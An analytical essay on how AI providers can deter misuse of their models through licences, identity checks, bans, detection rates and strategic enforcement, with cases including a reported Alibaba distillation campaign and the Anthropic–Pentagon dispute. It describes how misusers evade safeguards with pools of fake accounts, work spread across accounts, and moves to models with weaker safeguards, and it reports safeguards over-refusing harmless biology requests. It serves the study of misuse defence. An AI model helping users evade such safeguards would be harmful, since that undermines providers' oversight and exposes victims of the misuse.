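Licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, prohibit uses that would include making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people have used the models for this, yet Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuits against them. California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies on licences. It requires a developer to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A large company would probably comply, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous user could ignore the revocation.

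Henderson and Lemley conclude that lawmakers should prohibit harmful uses by statute, and that developers should rely more on technical measures than on doubtful contracts. A statute applies even to someone who never accepted a licence, but the police would still have to detect what people do on their own machines.

### Identity checks and trusted access

The most direct way to make a ban a greater loss to the person banned is to tie each account to a legal identity. Most people have only one, so the provider could recognise a banned person who came back. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account once it had the attacker's name, which suggests a reliable link between her accounts would have revealed it earlier.

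The market for fake accounts shows the limits of this approach. Verifying an account with a Japanese phone number costs about 19 times as much as with an American one, but still less than $5. DomainTools also found a seller offering TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. A chatbot provider could ask for more than a phone company does, such as a live video of the customer's face, and limit the number of accounts per identity document. This would stop many casual offenders from returning. Professionals could still pay to use someone else's identity, or steal one, and the ban would then fall on its owner.

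Identity checks would also burden users who follow the rules. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their political opinions, and a check would attach their names to those conversations. That would make a data breach more damaging and make it easier for governments to learn who had asked what. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents or victims of domestic abuse, have good reasons to stay anonymous. If one user in 1,000 intended serious misuse, a universal check would burden the other 999 to make it harder for that one to replace a banned account.

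A provider can limit these drawbacks by vetting only people who want its most dangerous capabilities. Under a trusted-access programme, applicants who pass the vetting get access that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI has one for researchers, and Anthropic at first restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Most of the benefit is technical prevention, since people who fail the vetting never get the capability. But those who pass also have more reason not to misuse it. A security researcher who loses trusted access can't replace it with a 50-cent phone verification, and may have to explain the loss to an employer.

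Vetting favours applicants who can easily document who they are. A large security company can supply references and a registered address, while a talented student in a poor country with equally good intentions may have neither. Thieves would also have more reason to target trusted accounts, so the provider would have to keep watching them after admission. The programme protects only capabilities that people can't get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, a person who fails the vetting or loses access can use that model instead.

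## Which users a threat can influence

The fifth premise is that users weigh the likely consequences before they act. Criminologists call a person's capacity and willingness to do this deterrability. Someone who is drunk or desperate may lack the capacity, while someone who is sure a rule is meant for other people may never bother to consider the consequences.

A person can weigh the penalty for breaking a rule and still break it. A fraudster who works out that a ban would cost him $10, and carries on, satisfies the fifth premise. The threat failed because it was too small. A heavier sanction might deter him, but it wouldn't deter someone who isn't thinking about sanctions.

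Some people would comply without a threat, some change their minds because of it, and some go ahead regardless. In the Australian experiment with fake pornography advertisements, about 27% of visitors would have turned back anyway, the most effective warning deterred another 25%, and 48% ignored it. A warning would probably deter a much smaller share of people who already had a plan.

Criminologists disagree about who is easiest to deter. One theory is that impulsive people respond least, because punishment comes later. Another is that conscience stops most law-abiding people before they think about punishment, so threats matter most to people who are seriously tempted.

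Tyler (2024) reviews the research in *Perceptual Deterrence* and concludes that threats often reduce rule-breaking, but only weakly. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Threats work better against crimes committed for money, such as burglary, than against crimes committed in the heat of the moment. Tyler also cites an estimate that a threat has little or no effect if people think the risk of punishment is below about 30%. A user who has broken a rule 20 times without consequences would probably think the risk is much lower than that.

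### Six kinds of user

The table shows what different users gain from misuse and what they would lose if banned. The last column is a judgement based on the cases below and the evidence on warnings and bans.

| User | Gain from misuse | What a ban takes away | Likely response to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or careless | Amusement or convenience | A personal account and its history | Many stop after a clear warning |
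| Opportunist | Some money, status or revenge | An account that is easy to replace | Depends on whether they fear consequences offline |
| Professional criminal | A living | A few hours of work | Replaces the account |
| State-backed group | Intelligence or influence | Accounts, and some secrecy | Replaces the account or uses another model |
| Rival developer | Training data for its own model | Part of a large pool of accounts | Moves to other accounts |
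| Person in crisis | Relief, or help with a harmful plan | Perhaps someone to talk to | May not think about it |

Providers publish their most notable cases, so curious and careless users rarely appear in their reports. These users are probably the easiest to deter, because they gain so little from misuse that even a small penalty outweighs it. They also do the least harm, though a cruel message or a fake nude can seriously hurt the person it targets.

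Opportunists have some reason to break the rules but have not made a career of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people who used groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic identified them as undergraduates in Hunan, China. It doesn't offer Claude in China, so a ban threatened to take away access they weren't supposed to have.

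But students have much to lose besides their accounts, such as a degree and the respect of their families. Kennedy, in *Reframing deterrence*, agrees with Nagin that informal sanctions like these can matter more than formal ones. A ban leads to an informal sanction only if someone else finds out about it. A letter to the students' university might have frightened them more than losing many accounts, though a mistaken letter could ruin an innocent student.

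Professional criminals can accept bans as a routine part of their business, but the person using the model may not be the one who decides how to use it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances. If some of these workers were captives, the threat of a ban could hardly deter them, because they had much worse punishments to fear from their bosses.

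State-backed groups may weigh the consequences of misuse carefully, but a provider can impose few that matter to them. The Next Web reports that a consultant in Bamako, who Anthropic believes was working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Even a permanent ban takes away only future help if it comes after the software is finished. Exposure may hurt a state more than a ban, especially if it reveals an intelligence operation, but a government that openly spies on its citizens may not care.

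The fifth premise often fails for people in crisis, such as the user in Klyman's example who seeks help with self-harm. Threatening such people could also harm them if they stop confiding in the chatbot and have nobody else to talk to. The provider can still refuse to help with self-harm and direct the person to a crisis line. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned after a ban, which suggests that a person planning violence may be organised enough to evade a sanction and still not be deterred by it.

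### Alibaba and the copying of Claude

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids distilling Claude into a competing model without permission. This rule protects Anthropic's business, so breaking it is not obviously misuse in the sense of harming others. Anthropic argues that it is, because the copy gains dangerous capabilities without Claude's safeguards.

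In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of illicit distillation. It attributed the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba. The operators instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. At the campaign's peak, the operators sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

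Anthropic had given a much lower figure in June, when it told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The campaign continued after the letter, and Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

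Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to curb China's technological progress. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accuses. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

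If Anthropic is right, the campaign is a clear test of bans against a calculating opponent. The operators set up the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that looked residential. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Even at $20 per account, replacing the whole first pool would have cost about $100,000, very little for a company that trains frontier models.

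Publicity did not stop distillation either, though it might have reduced it. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and all three appear again in the September report. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone.

Technical safeguards had a more visible effect on one company. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they considered the safeguards there weaker. They weighed what they stood to gain and lose, as the fifth premise requires. The safeguards reduced what they could gain from Claude Fable, which led them to target other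 models but not to stop.

Only a government could make a heavier threat. Alibaba is a large company with foreign customers, so trade restrictions could cost it far more than losing a pool of fake accounts would. A provider's evidence of misuse may therefore deter more than its bans do, if a government trusts the evidence and is willing to act on it.

### The dispute with the US Department of Defense

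A usage policy should influence a government department more than it influences almost any other customer. Like a large company, a department has lawyers who read the terms, and it cannot return under a false name after being banned. But it may be powerful enough to demand a different policy, as the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) did in its dispute with Anthropic.

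According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Its looser usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy's two prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically, see the Department's prompts or shut down a deployed model.

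In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

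Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In March, the Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

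The Department argued that the government should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. Officials also feared that Anthropic might make Claude stop working during an operation. They cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. They also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its rules only if the Department called to ask in real time.

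Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

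On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside one of the designations. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law behind the second designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

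The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered. The appeals court's majority answered that the Department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the case was still open in November.

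In this dispute the customer threatened the provider. Anthropic's main sanction was to stop supplying Claude, but Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors. The Department could threaten Anthropic's business with every federal agency and military contractor. A smaller customer would have far less leverage, and a smaller provider might have given way.

Still, the Department seems to have taken the policy seriously. Anthropic had no way to detect a violation, so an institution that cared only about getting caught could have kept the contract and ignored the two restrictions. The Department instead spent months trying to remove them. It may have objected mainly to the principle, or worried about future models that would refuse such work. But large institutions often treat a written obligation as binding even when no outsider can detect a violation, because their lawyers and auditors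 treat it that way. Contracts therefore deter institutions more than one would expect from detection rates alone, provided that the institution accepts the terms.

### Authority without fear

In his order of 27 February, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The accusation raises the question of why anyone, including an ordinary user, should feel obliged to follow a company's rules.

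Tyler argues that people obey authorities mainly because they consider them legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed, and less because they fear punishment. Perceived legitimacy depends largely on fair procedure. People want a chance to state their case, consistent and unbiased decisions, an explanation, and respectful treatment. According to Tyler, relying on legitimacy also takes fewer resources than relying on punishment, because people who feel obliged to obey don't need watching.

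Much of this research compares what people believe with what they say they do, so it shares a weakness with the surveys of employees. People who follow the rules may get on better with the authorities and therefore think well of them. Tyler cites better evidence from a trial of hot-spot policing, in which officers trained in fair procedure patrolled the target areas. Crime fell, and people came to see the police as more legitimate. This suggests that enforcement and legitimacy can support each other.

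The threat of a penalty can also conflict with moral reasons to comply. In a study of Israeli day-care centres, Gneezy and Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A user who sees a penalty as an acceptable consequence of a forbidden request might similarly stop asking whether the request is wrong. This is probably more likely with a throttle or a temporary suspension than with a ban, because the user keeps the account.

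A private company can have some authority of this kind, since people accept the decisions of referees and employers they did not elect. But an AI provider is at a disadvantage because users have no say in its rules, most never read the policy, and the company profits from some of its prohibitions. Its rule against fraud can still gain authority because nearly everyone already thinks fraud is wrong, but there is much less moral agreement to support a rule against building a competing model.

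A provider can therefore use fair procedures even if it cannot claim democratic authority. A notice that names the broken rule, explains the decision in plain language and offers a real appeal meets several of Tyler's criteria. It may not influence a professional fraudster, but it could help a careless user accept the rule and keep following it when no classifier is monitoring their use.

### Excuses for breaking a rule

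People who accept a rule can still persuade themselves that breaking it is all right this time, which criminologists call neutralisation. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) applied the idea to workplace computer rules and found that employees who accepted common excuses were more willing to break security policies. Formal sanctions no longer predicted employees' intentions once the excuses were taken into account. Like most surveys of employees, the study can't show that excuses cause violations.

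AI users can easily make the same excuses. A marketer may decide that a few fake reviews hurt nobody, and a student may blame a deadline. A developer that copies Claude can tell itself that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Some excuses contain a fair point, which makes them more persuasive.

A threat of punishment doesn't rebut a user's excuse for breaking the rules. If a marketer believes that fake reviews are harmless, a warning about bans may only make the provider seem petty. A short explanation that fake reviews mislead customers and take business from honest competitors might work better. However, it would work only on someone whose excuse is sincere. In the pornography experiment, warnings about harm were also less effective than those about illegality and tracing.

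### Lawful users who stay away

The users most likely to respond to a threat are often those the provider has least reason to deter. They read the rules, use their real names and need their accounts. Suppose 100,000 people have lawful reasons to ask about malware and 1,000 want to use it in an attack. A stern warning that deters 2% of the lawful users and 30% of the attackers would turn away 2,000 lawful users and 300 attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 300 would have done and how much the 2,000 needed the answers.

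Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) provides some evidence that people avoid lawful information when they feel watched. He examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and did not quickly recover.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew many readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the later fall in traffic may have been interest returning to normal. Penney found no similar fall for less sensitive articles, which makes a chilling effect more plausible, but the bombing would not have raised traffic to those articles in the first place. Page views also can't show why any individual stopped reading. Chatbot users might react more strongly than Wikipedia readers, because they often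 have an account in their own name and reveal more in a conversation than in a search.

Biologists face a real risk of coming under suspicion. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical fields. A scientist who knows this may avoid legitimate questions for fear of looking like a threat.

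The problem is worse for safety researchers, because their work can require them to break the rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Companies would also commit to protecting these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent reviewers decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues argue that without such protection, companies can choose their own critics, and cautious researchers will avoid tests that could find flaws before criminals do.

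An attacker could claim to be a researcher to gain the safe harbour's protection. Independent review would help, since an attacker would have to give a name and describe a project, but it would also slow research and favour people at well-known universities. The safe harbour need not protect everything a researcher does. For example, it could cover testing whether a model will write ransomware but not releasing the ransomware, since the researcher can report the result without doing so.

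The idea of protecting researchers' accounts has won more support from researchers, many of whom signed the open letter calling for it, than from the authorities and companies that could adopt it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI trustworthiness research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It considered the companies' control of their own platforms a more important obstacle than that law. This reasoning, if anything, strengthens the case for protecting researchers' accounts. OpenAI still bans unsolicited safety testing, so researchers who obey its rules must ask its permission before looking for faults in its product.

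## The detection and enforcement rates a provider would need

Users who weigh the consequences differ in what they gain from misuse and what they would lose from a ban, so no single detection rate would deter them all. Simple arithmetic gives the rate that would deter each user. Most of the dollar amounts below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what most misuse is worth to the people who commit it.

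### A single violation

Suppose a violation is worth *b* dollars to a user, a sanction would cost him *s* dollars, and he thinks the provider will impose it with probability *p*. If he keeps the gain whatever the provider does, he expects to gain *b* and lose *p* × *s*. The threat deters him if:

*p > b / s*

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 paper) assumes that an offender has the same income from a crime whether or not a court convicts him, and that a conviction only subtracts the penalty. A scammer whose victim has already paid is in this position when the provider closes his account.

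A provider that acts sooner may take the gain away as well, for example by closing the account before the model has finished the malware. The user then gains *b* only if he escapes, so he expects (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *s*. The threat deters him if:

*p > b / (b + s)*

Suppose a ban costs the user $30, enough to cover a new $20 subscription and half an hour's work at $20 an hour. To deter a violation worth $5, the provider must punish more than 17% of violations if users keep the gain, or 14% if they lose it. For a violation worth $500, no rate is high enough if the user keeps the gain, since even a certain ban leaves him $470 better off. If he loses it, the provider must punish more than 94% of violations. Acting before the user benefits therefore matters much more when the gain is large.

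These rates are the risk of punishment that users perceive. A provider that sanctions only half of the violations it detects would need to detect 33% of all violations to punish 17%. If users also think the risk is half its true level, the provider would need to detect 67% for them to perceive a 17% risk.

In Becker's model, a government can make up for a low risk of punishment with harsher penalties. A provider can't do this with bans, because a ban never costs a user more than the cheapest way around it. With *s* capped at $30, the provider has to rely on detection.

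To deter a user, the expected penalty only has to exceed what they gain over their next best option. If a scammer could make $500 with a provider's model and $490 with an open-weight one, he gains only $10 by using the provider's model, and a 33% chance of losing $30 is about enough to make him switch. The provider would deter misuse of its own model, but the victims would lose almost as much as before.

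### Repeated use of one account

Misuse that earns money usually takes more than one session. If the provider catches each violating session with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it catches the user at least once in *n* sessions is:

*1 − (1 − q)^n*

A weak detector can find most heavy violators because each violating session is another chance to catch them. A provider that catches only 2% of violating sessions would catch 64% of users with 50 such sessions, but only about 10% of users with five.

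But finding most heavy users doesn't make their misuse unprofitable. Let each successful session be worth *g* and a replacement account cost *c*. If a caught session yields nothing and the provider closes the account at once, an account lasts for (1 − *q*)/*q* successful sessions on average. At a detection rate of 2%, that is 49 sessions. If each is worth $5, the account earns $245 before the user has to spend $30 on the next one. Accounts lose money only if:

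*q > g / (g + c)*

With these amounts, the provider must catch more than 14% of sessions. At that rate, an account lasts for six successful sessions on average and earns $30, which pays for its replacement. The threshold is the same as for a single violation because the user faces the same odds and stakes in every session. Repetition makes it more likely that the provider will eventually catch him, but it does not lower the expected profit from the next session.

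Delay quickly raises the detection rate a provider needs. If the user gets three more successful sessions while the provider investigates, the required rate rises from 14% to 25%. If he gets six, those sessions alone cover the cost of the new account, and no detection rate is high enough to deter him. A provider that takes three weeks to close an account may therefore be unable to deter even petty misuse, however good its classifiers are.

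The formula also overstates detection because it assumes that each session is an independent chance to catch the user. A classifier that misses a user's method once will probably miss it again. Suppose 4% of violators use a method that the classifier catches half the time, and the other 96% use one that it never catches. The classifier still catches 2% of violating sessions on average, but after 50 sessions it will have caught only 4% of the violators, instead of the 64% given by the formula. The users it misses are likely to be the most skilled, who may also test several phrasings on a spare account before attempting serious misuse.

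A skilled user can also spread the work over several accounts. Suppose a provider flags 10% of violating sessions and bans an account after three flags. A user who runs 50 sessions on one account has an 89% chance of a ban. If the user runs five sessions on each of ten accounts, the chance of losing at least one account is about 8%. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests defences that track users across sessions and acknowledges that they rely on a stable identifier, such as an account. It suggests that providers make disposable identities harder to get, for example with stronger checks on identity or payment. In the example, this would force the user onto fewer accounts and make each banned account harder to replace.

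### When nearly everyone is innocent

Because violators are rare, even a small error rate would make a provider ban many innocent people.

A hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to violators. Its detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, so it flags 9,000 violators' accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the provider banned every flagged account, only about 8% of the bans would be correct.

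In general, if *r* is the base rate (the share of accounts that are violating the policy), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

*Share of bans that are correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)*

For nine in ten bans to be correct, the provider could ban only about 1,000 innocent users along with the 9,000 violators. That requires a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the 0.1% in the example. Catching every violator without lowering the false positive rate would raise the share of correct bans only from 8% to 9%.

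Security engineers met this problem in systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and that the necessary rate may be unattainably low. In tests, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused between 2% and 5% of harmless biology requests, thousands of times the error rate that the provider in this example could tolerate for bans.

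The acceptable error rate depends on how common the misuse is. If one account in 100 were breaking a rule, such as one against fake reviews, a false positive rate of about one in 1,000 would make nine in ten bans correct. The rarest kinds of misuse, which include some of the most dangerous, are therefore the hardest to punish automatically. A provider might reasonably accept more mistakes when the possible harm is mass murder, but it would then have more reason to restrict an account during an investigation than to close it outright.

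Errors also accumulate over time, so an innocent user's risk of being banned rises with use, just as a repeat offender's does. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000 and the provider bans on a single flag, a user who has 500 conversations a year has a 0.5% chance of being mistakenly banned that year. With 100 million such users, that is about 500,000 mistaken bans a year.

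One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when few users are hackers, someone flagged by even a good system may be no more likely to be a hacker than a normal user. It proposes waiting-time policies instead of responding to every signal. Suppose a provider bans only accounts that its detector flags twice. If the two flags were independent, it would ban 8,100 violators and only about 100 innocent users. But a crime novelist who is flagged once will probably write another suspicious scene. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged users get a second flag, the provider would ban about 10,000 innocent people, and more than half of its bans would again be mistakes.

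Human reviewers would need about 9,100 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 109,000 flagged accounts, or a month's work for 57 people. A large company could afford this, but five minutes may not be enough to judge an ambiguous case.

Greater caution also reduces the number of users whom the threat of a ban can deter, and the violations it no longer deters are the more profitable ones. Suppose a provider reaches an acceptable false positive rate only by letting its detection rate fall from 90% to 40%. If a ban costs a user $30, a 90% risk of being caught deters violations worth up to $27 if users who are caught keep the gain, or $270 if they lose it. A 40% risk deters violations worth only up to $12 or $20, respectively.

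### Wrongful bans and the incentive to comply

Mistaken bans weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between the risks of violating and complying, so the break-even formula has to include both. For a user who keeps the gain, it becomes:

*risk of a ban for violating − risk of a ban for complying > b / s*

The economist Ivan Png derived this condition for the courts in 1986. If a violation is worth $5 to a user and a ban would cost them $30, violators must face a ban risk more than about 17 percentage points higher than compliant users do. A 20% risk for violators is enough if compliant users are never banned. If compliant users face a 5% risk, the difference falls to 15 points and the violation becomes worthwhile.

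Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could steal another €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. In the first study, with 48 students, 29% stole when the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else. When they fined only half of the thieves, 81% stole. When they fined every thief but also half of the students who had not stolen, 87% stole.

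In a second study, 144 different students each made one decision. When half of the thieves escaped, 75% stole, and when half of the honest students were fined, 92% stole. Punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more, apparently because of the amounts at stake rather than the students' sense of justice. A wrongful fine took the only €10 an honest student had, while a thief who escaped ended up with €20 instead of €10, and most people care more about their first €10 than their second. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting amounts to reverse this difference, letting thieves escape weakened deterrence more.

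The experiment exaggerates the effect for an AI provider. The fine equaled the amount stolen, so any error made theft the better bet, and an error rate of 50% is far higher than any provider's is likely to be. A false positive rate of 0.1% would narrow the gap between violators' and compliant users' chances of being punished by only a tenth of a percentage point. Wrongful bans should matter more to groups that attract suspicion, such as security researchers.

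Rizzolli and Stanca also review objections to Png's result. A wrongful conviction may strengthen deterrence if onlookers believe the person was guilty. Henrik Lando has argued that convicting the wrong person for a crime does not weaken deterrence, because someone who commits a crime runs the same risk of being wrongly convicted of another. The same can be true of AI users. If any user's innocent conversations carry a 5% risk of a mistaken ban, and a violation carries a separate 20% risk, the violator's total risk is 24%, which is 19 points higher than a compliant user's. That difference is still enough to deter the $5 violation. Png's larger effect applies when only compliant users risk a mistaken ban.

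Mistaken bans give honest users a reason to leave, even when they don't weaken the incentive to comply. If many honest users left for this reason, violators would make up a larger share of the remaining users.

### Limited capacity and where to use it

The discussion so far has assumed that each user's risk of being caught depends only on the provider. But if the provider can investigate only a limited number of cases, that risk also depends on how many other people are breaking the rules.

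Suppose a provider can sanction 1,000 people a month, and users stop breaking a rule if they think their risk of being sanctioned is above 20%. If 2,000 people break the rule, each faces a 50% risk and they stop, but if 10,000 break it, the risk is only 10% and they continue. The tipping point is 5,000 violators. The same provider can therefore end up with hardly any misuse or a great deal of it, depending on how many people were breaking the rule at the start.

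Kleiman (2005) calls this "enforcement swamping" in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report submitted to the US Department of Justice. In its main example, a thousand commuters park illegally in a shoppers' car park every day to avoid paying $10 for a legal space. A ticket costs $30, but the only warden can write 100 tickets a day, so the expected penalty is $3. The commuters are behaving rationally, but it would also be rational for them all to park legally, because anyone who broke the rule alone would be sure to get a ticket.

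Hiring more wardens for a while could get most commuters to stop parking illegally. Four wardens would raise the expected penalty to $12, and each commuter who stopped would increase the risk for the rest. Once few people were parking illegally, one warden would be enough again. In the AI example, a temporary increase to 2,500 sanctions a month would raise the risk for 10,000 violators to 25%. When fewer than 5,000 violators were left, the provider could go back to 1,000 sanctions a month.

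The single warden could also get everyone to pay for parking by always starting at the front of the car park. The 100 cars nearest the front would then be certain to get tickets. Their drivers would learn to pay, and as the front spaces emptied, the warden would ticket cars further back until everyone had learned to pay. If the warden spread the same 100 tickets evenly, each commuter would face a 10% risk, which deters none of them.

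Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates the argument with two people. Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. But if the authorities announce that they will always punish Al first, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too. The authorities get both men to comply without punishing anyone, which they could not do if they kept the order secret.

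An AI provider could concentrate on one kind of misuse at a time. Suppose the 10,000 violators are divided equally among five kinds of misuse. If the provider uses all 1,000 sanctions on one kind, those 2,000 violators face a 50% risk and have reason to stop. The provider can then turn to the next kind, keeping a few sanctions in reserve for anyone who goes back to the first. The other 8,000 face no risk in the meantime, but the 10% risk they faced before was not deterring them.

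Concentrated enforcement is also easier to notice. Kleiman notes that a commuter used to a 10% risk would expect tickets on two successive days only 1% of the time, so two in a row suggest that something has changed. A rise in risk from 10% to 40% could take weeks or months to notice. Announcements speed this up, as long as they reach the people concerned. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of programmes that deliver such warnings directly to likely offenders, cites the view that a deterrent threat is best seen as "a form of advertising". But Kleiman warns against bluffing, because a threat that isn't carried out makes the next one less believable.

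It is less clear whom a provider should target first. *Strategic Enforcement* considers a policy of punishing the worst violators first. Nobody wants to be among the worst, so everyone scales down, at relatively low cost to the authorities. Violators stop scaling down at a level of lawbreaking they are collectively unwilling to reduce, and below that level they are safe from punishment. For an AI provider, this policy could reduce the volume of spam or fake reviews, but it would do little about misuse where one success is a disaster.

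Shimshack and Ward (2018) found a reason to target infrequent violators instead. In American data on water pollution, an additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at this group. Maintaining the threat took fewer sanctions because regulators seldom had to carry it out, not because these polluters were more responsive to it. Both approaches could make sense for an AI provider, which could threaten occasional violators and remove persistent ones. However, unlike a factory, a banned user can return under a false name the next day, and a persistent violator who looks like a new customer may receive the milder treatment meant for occasional ones.

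Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in half a year, so AI providers do not always lack enforcement capacity, at least for automatic bans. Kleiman's argument about scarce capacity applies mainly to sanctions that need human judgement, such as investigations of organised groups and referrals to the police. It also assumes that the punishment is a real loss to the offender. A commuter loses $30 to a parking ticket, but a fraudster who can replace a banned account for a few dollars has no reason to stop.

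### Users who adapt to the detector

In all of these examples, a user either breaks the rule or complies. Real users can also keep breaking it while changing whatever the detector looks for. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models this response mathematically for detectors of AI-written text, which schools and conferences use to discourage people from having a language model write for them.

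In the model, a detector measures one feature of a text, such as the number of stock phrases typical of AI writing, and flags the text if the feature exceeds a threshold. Writers choose how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result, weighing the quality of the text, the effort of writing and editing, and the penalty for being flagged. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that introducing the detector can lead some writers to use the language model more.

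In an invented example, an author's own draft contains two stock phrases and a language model's draft contains four. Each phrase lowers the text's value by $3, but the model's draft has better arguments and saves time, which together are worth $5.50. Without a detector, the author's own draft loses $6 and the model's loses a net $6.50, so the author writes the text without the model.

Now the school introduces a detector that flags any stock phrase, and a severe penalty for flagged text. Both drafts need editing, which restores the lost quality but takes $8 worth of effort for the author's own draft and $13 for the model's. After subtracting the $5.50, the model's draft costs $7.50, which is less than $8, so the author switches to it. The model's extra stock phrases matter less than before because the author has to edit either draft anyway. A harsher penalty would not change this, because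 edited text is never penalized.

The result holds only if users can edit the feature away, the feature makes the text worse, and the effort of editing rises slowly enough as the text contains more of the feature. If users can't disguise their texts, or if the feature makes a text better, the detector never increases AI use in this model. Even when the conditions hold, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove only that some possible author would use AI more, not that the average author would.

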